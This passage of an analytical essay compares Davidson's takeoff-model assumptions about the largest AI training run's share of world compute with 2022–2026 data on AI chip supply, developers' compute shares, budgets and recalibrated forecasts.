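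| AI chips counted | H100-equivalents (millions) | FLOP per year | Grok 4's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by mid-2025 | 12 | 3.7 × 10^29 | 0.13% |
| Running at end of 2025, one-quarter lag | 16 | 5.0 × 10^29 | 0.10% |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 | 6.2 × 10^29 | 0.08% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so measuring world compute in 8-bit operations would halve every share in the table.

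Davidson's starting share of 0.01%, growing 55% a year, reaches 0.05% by mid-2025. This forecast was close to the actual share partly by luck, because he greatly underestimated both the largest run and the world's compute, and the two errors mostly cancelled. His growth rates put the largest run at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by then, but Grok 4 used 12 times that. They put the world's stock of compute at about 8 × 10^28 FLOP a year, but AI chips alone provided nearly five times that.

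The share is harder to estimate for late 2026 because no training run larger than Grok 4's has a public estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of AI chips grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by December, and Grok 4's training run would be only 0.03% of that stock's compute.

The largest run of 2026 was almost certainly bigger than Grok 4. The biggest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If it spent 100 days on one run at 40% of peak speed, the utilisation that Dean (2025) assumes in *Compute Forecast*, the run would use 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 0.15% of the world's AI compute. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and extending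 that trend from Grok 4 gives a higher estimate of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 0.3%. Davidson's path reaches 0.11% at the end of 2026.

A single data centre probably cannot push the share much higher. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, a common outside estimate for GPT-4, the 70 runs would use 0.3% of the AI compute running at the time. Epoch AI found that the record for AI compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock of AI compute has grown.

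### How the choice of chips changes the growth rate

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after Davidson's cut-off for the largest known run, and released it in March 2023. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as Davidson's figure for PaLM, so the true share in 2022 was about ten times his estimate.

The table compares the three runs under the narrowest and broadest counts of chips. For AI chips in 2022, it uses the total of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year implied by Davidson's market figures. Epoch AI's sales data give 9 × 10^27 FLOP a year for chips sold during 2022, mostly by Nvidia, which is consistent with that total once older chips are added. The broad count for 2025 assumes that the capacity of all other chips either stayed at Lohn's 2022 total or tripled.

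| Chips counted | PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2022) | Grok 4 (2025) | Yearly growth since PaLM | Yearly growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | 0.016% | 0.15% | 0.13% | 70% | About zero |
| All chips, including those in phones | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05–0.09% | 130–150% | 55–75% |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest known training run's share of the world's compute rose at about Davidson's pre-wake-up rate or slightly faster if all chips are counted, but did not rise if only AI chips are counted.

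The two counts differ because they treat a switch from phone processors to AI chips differently. When TSMC switches a production line this way, the stock of AI chips grows faster, but the total of all chips may hardly change, so in a count of all chips the switch appears as a rising training share. Dean estimates that AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, which left plenty of capacity to switch.

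Davidson's equations count all chips, so the lower row is closer to what his parameter means. The upper row is a better guide to how far a developer could scale up quickly, because AI chips are the ones it could use. The choice matters less than it did, since the two counts differed by a factor of about 15 in 2022 but less than 3 by 2025.

### One run, one company and one company's budget

A company's share of the world's chips is far larger than the share any of its training runs uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running then.

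| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of running AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

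Together they had about 38%. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

Only a small part of a company's compute goes to its largest run. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of that period, cost about $400 million, or 6% of the total.

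These figures give a rough check on the share of a single run:

> run's share = company's share × part of its compute spent on the run × utilisation × fleet adjustment

OpenAI had about 5.8% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2024. It spent 6% of its compute on the run, and a utilisation of 40% is reasonable. The fleet adjustment is about 0.55, because OpenAI's fleet nearly quadrupled during the year and averaged only 55% of its final size. Multiplying these four factors gives 0.08%, close to the direct estimate for Grok 4.

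Experiments are the main reason the largest run gets such a small share of compute. Developers test ideas in many smaller runs before they commit to a big one, and Epoch AI estimates that these experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other large use is serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and brings in revenue that helps pay for more chips.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, makes it harder to define a single training run. A developer can apply it in several rounds to a model it has already trained, using extra compute to improve that model instead of training a larger new one. The training share is higher if every round counts towards the original run than if each round counts as a separate run.

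Dean expects the competition to continue. In his projection for 2027, the leading company spends 35% of its compute on experiments, 20% on generating training data and about 20% each on training runs and serving customers. Most of the rest goes to running AI systems that do research. If this company had 20% of the world's AI compute and put all its training compute into one run, the formula would give a share of about 0.9%.

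Davidson's ceiling of 10% looks very high by this arithmetic. A company that had half the world's AI chips and devoted half its compute to one run would reach about 5%. A run that used 30% of the world's chips for four months at 40% utilisation would reach only 4%.

OpenAI would run out of money sooner. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, roughly the 2024 price, that would buy 25 billion hours. Even if OpenAI spent the whole budget on one run, that run would use only about 2% of world compute.

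### Chip supply grew much faster than Davidson assumed

Davidson expected the largest training run to grow rapidly mainly by taking a rising share of world compute. Since GPT-4, most of the growth has come from a larger supply of AI chips.

In Davidson's model, chip spending grows 22% a year after wake-up. Adding 25% for cheaper computing, supply grows at an instantaneous rate of 47%, or 1.6-fold a year. In Dean's forecast, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year through 2027, an instantaneous rate of 81%. He attributes 1.65-fold growth to the number of chips and 1.35-fold to their efficiency.

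Even this was too low at first. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 110%. Its figures for new capacity show growth of about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Dean's forecast of concentration was more accurate. He predicted that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute would grow 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's share of all AI chips sold rose from about 5.8% to 8.7% during 2025, also a 1.5-fold increase. The largest run's share may not have grown at the same rate, because OpenAI can use its extra chips for experiments and for serving customers.

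Supply growth may still slow to the pace in Davidson's model. Dean expects AI chips to run up against TSMC's total production capacity after 2027. Until then, AI chip production can grow by displacing other products, but afterwards TSMC will have to build more factories. This limit would cut growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year, an instantaneous rate of 22%, which is the same as Davidson's figure for spending.

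Companies' shares would matter much more in that world. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

### Whether wake-up has happened

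Investment in AI already looks much as Davidson expected after wake-up. He estimated the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year. By 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP. The 2026 figure includes buildings and power equipment, but these cannot explain a fiftyfold difference. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

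The model's formal test is whether AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which corresponds to about $3 trillion a year in wages. AI companies' revenue is far below that. Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, after tripling in the first quarter. But revenue is weak evidence about the threshold, because the test includes tasks that firms could hand to AI but haven't, and firms may pay much less for AI than they used to pay in wages. Given how fast coding agents spread in 2026, it is plausible that AI has reached 6%, but nobody has measured this directly.

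Investors did not wait for the 6% automation threshold, where the model puts its single jump in investment. New chip capacity grew fastest in 2023, when AI could automate much less than it can now.

The model also ties faster chip production to a sudden rise in the training share. But chip supply has grown faster than Davidson's post-wake-up rate for several years, while the largest known run has used roughly the same share of AI chips. If wake-up has happened, developers have so far spread the extra chips over many uses.

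### Putting newer numbers into the model

A 2025 recalibration of the Full Takeoff Model moved its forecast for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. It raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, because training FLOP had been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. This change alone brought the forecast forward to late 2034.

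The other main change was a lower estimate of the compute needed for AGI, from 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms to 2 × 10^32. The lower figure is based on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the model's central case reaches full automation in late 2028. The 2030 date is an average that also includes a more conservative scenario, which ends in 2035.

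The recalibration raised growth in the training share from 55% to 150% a year before wake-up, and from 110% to 150% afterwards. The old settings show that the online model uses the higher of Davidson's two post-wake-up rates. The reasoning for the new rate was that spending on training had grown 2.5-fold a year while the chip industry as a whole had not expanded much, so the growth must have come from a rising share. The new rate fits the count of all chips, which gives 130–150% growth since PaLM, but not the count of AI chips.

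The recalibration may also contain a unit error. It treats 150% as 2.5-fold growth a year, but Davidson derived the old settings as instantaneous rates, and an instantaneous rate of 150% means 4.5-fold growth a year. From 0.01% in mid-2022, the share would reach the 10% ceiling around the start of 2030 at 2.5-fold growth and in early 2027 at 4.5-fold.

Changing how fast the share grows after wake-up had almost no effect on the forecast dates. Raising the post-wake-up growth rate of chip spending from 19% to 40% shortened takeoff by only about four months.

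Faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency also reduces the time that a further rise in the share would save. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, together they add 0.88 orders of magnitude a year. Without help from AI, a tenfold rise in the share would then shorten takeoff by about 14 months, compared with three years at Davidson's growth rates.

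### Whether the ratio means anything yet

Several later forecasts don't use Davidson's parameter. Dean starts from the world's stock of compute, multiplies it by one company's share and divides that company's compute among its uses. Epoch AI's projections of how many large models developers will train take investment in the largest run as a direct input, much as Cotra did. GATE, an economic model Epoch published in 2025, calculates investment from its returns, whereas users of Davidson's model set the growth rate of investment by hand. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 tracks a leading developer's compute instead of a single run's share of the world total.

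There is a good reason to avoid the ratio: while the share is tiny, the size of the largest run has little to do with the world's stock of compute. The size of Grok 4 depended on xAI's money, engineers and data centres. If other companies had bought twice as many chips, Grok 4 would have been no larger, yet in Davidson's equation the largest run doubles whenever the world's stock doubles and the share stays fixed. A forecaster could get the share about right, as Davidson did for 2025, and still underestimate the largest run by a factor of 12.

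Davidson would defend his choice by saying he needs the share because it has an upper limit. A forecast in dollars has no such limit, so it can imply that one company buys more chips than exist. Near the limit, a developer can expand only by taking chips from someone else or waiting for factories to make more.

Companies were already competing for chips in this way in 2026. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% during the year, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI had 11% of the world's running AI chips, so it could increase its share at most ninefold, but a single training run at 0.1% of world compute could still grow 100-fold before reaching Davidson's ceiling.
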